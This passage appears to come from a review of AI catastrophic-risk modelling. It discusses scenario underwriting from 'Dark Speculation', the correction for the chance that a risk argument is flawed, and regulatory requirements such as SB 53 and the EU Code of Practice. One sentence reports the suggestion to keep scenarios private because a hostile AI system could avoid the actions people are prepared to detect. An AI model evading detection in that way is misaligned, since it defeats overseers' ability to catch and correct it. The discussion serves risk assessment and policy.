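Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose continually inventing new scenarios. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Their procedure is meant to move catastrophes out of the unimagined group before they happen.

It is based on an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme. Officials described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta and asked insurers to estimate their losses. The version for AI has six steps:

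1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the damage it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters observe real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the revised risk estimate.
6. It writes a new story and repeats the process.

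If the underwriters estimate that event k happens λₖ times a year and causes an average loss of ξₖ, the expected yearly loss from the imagined events is Σ λₖξₖ. An analyst outside the exercise thinks of event k with probability πₖ, so that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − πₖ)λₖξₖ on average for event k. An event with a 1 in 200 chance per year and a loss of $20 billion has an expected yearly loss of $100 million. If πₖ is 0.3, the analyst misses $70 million of it on average.

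This calculation assumes the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. If they put the probability five times too high, the exercise gives an expected loss of $500 million, which is $400 million too high. An analyst who had never thought of the event would underestimate the expected loss by only $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues address this problem by separating the writers from the underwriters, so that someone with no stake in a frightening story can give it a very low probability. In their model, exaggeration falls if the underwriters' errors get smaller as the catastrophe gets larger. This seems doubtful, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest catastrophes.

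The stories' level of detail creates another difficulty. A radioactive bomb has almost no chance of exploding at one particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a given day. If underwriters cost exactly that event, thousands of such stories would add very little to the total. If they cost all radioactive bombs in American cities, a later story about Chicago would count part of the same risk again. Carpenter and colleagues note that analysts can add losses across categories only if the categories don't overlap, so the agency would have to define a category around each story before the underwriters cost it.

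The paper illustrates the method with a story about a terrorist who uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Dividing the story into stages helps officials plan, because they can look for a point at which to intervene. But the paper does not estimate the probability of the attack or the loss it would cause, and it reports no trial of the procedure on AI. The Atlanta exercise covers only the easier half of the task, because insurers were asked what they would lose if the bomb exploded, not how likely an explosion was.

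In a small, inexpensive trial, two groups of underwriters could independently price the same ten scenarios. If their probability estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, the combined risk estimate would mean little, although the scenarios might still help officials prepare.

In the paper's model, the agency should keep writing stories as long as the expected benefit of another one exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting it. That benefit depends on what nobody has yet imagined, which the agency would have to estimate to apply the rule. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that a long list of stories could make analysts overconfident about what it leaves out. They also suggest keeping some stories private, because a hostile AI system could avoid the actions that people are prepared to detect.

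### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Analysts can also allow for structural error without listing alternative models or scenarios. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

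A report might calculate a risk of one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The estimate rises to about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

The formula matters much less when the calculated risk is high. With the same allowance for error, a risk of 10% stays at about 10%. The formula therefore adds little to SaferAI's ransomware estimates, but it would matter if an AI developer claimed aviation-level reliability. Wisakanto and colleagues mention aviation requirements that limit the probability of catastrophic failure to less than one in a billion per flight hour.

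*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk at Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much greater than the estimated probability.

One objection is that the two extra numbers, the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw, are both guesses. If each is 1 in 100, the total risk becomes 1 in 10,000. If they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the total is two in a billion. These totals differ by a factor of 50,000, and the original calculation does not help anyone choose between them.

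Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are unlikely to be available, but they offer some evidence about how often arguments fail. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Hospital studies suggest that staff make dosing errors in 1 to 2% of cases. These figures make a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 look reasonable or even optimistic, but they come from other fields and don't measure the risk if an argument is flawed.

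The formula is still useful for testing claims of very low risk. If 1 in 1,000 arguments is flawed, an analyst who claims a total risk near one in a billion has to show that the risk would be no more than about one in a million even if the argument failed. Adding a second argument can lower the total. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and fail independently, both fail one time in a million. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 when both fail, the total is about two in a billion. But if one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the total is about one in 10 million, so the benefit depends heavily on how different the arguments are.

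### Use by developers, regulators and standards bodies

By late 2026, some regulators were asking for AI risk assessments without specifying how to build the models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues report that the code does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it means. They also say that unresolved methodological and institutional problems are limiting the adoption of risk modelling.

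California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and publish the results. These thresholds specify how severe an event must be, but not how probable it can acceptably be. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

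Many of the thresholds in AI companies' frameworks are qualitative, such as whether a system gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The companies could use the results of their capability tests as inputs to any of the models described here.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk management standards from standards bodies address systems built for narrow tasks. They judge that established risk methods are still used comparatively little for the most advanced systems. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, though listing misuses is much simpler than assigning probabilities to them.

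The workbook for Wisakanto's method is public, but that does not show that companies use it to make decisions. Touzet and colleagues describe a more formal arrangement in which developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with predetermined limits. Governments would have to decide how much risk they will tolerate. Auditors would have to say how much of the risk a model leaves out, because if the model provides only a lower bound, the actual risk could exceed the limit even when the result is below it.
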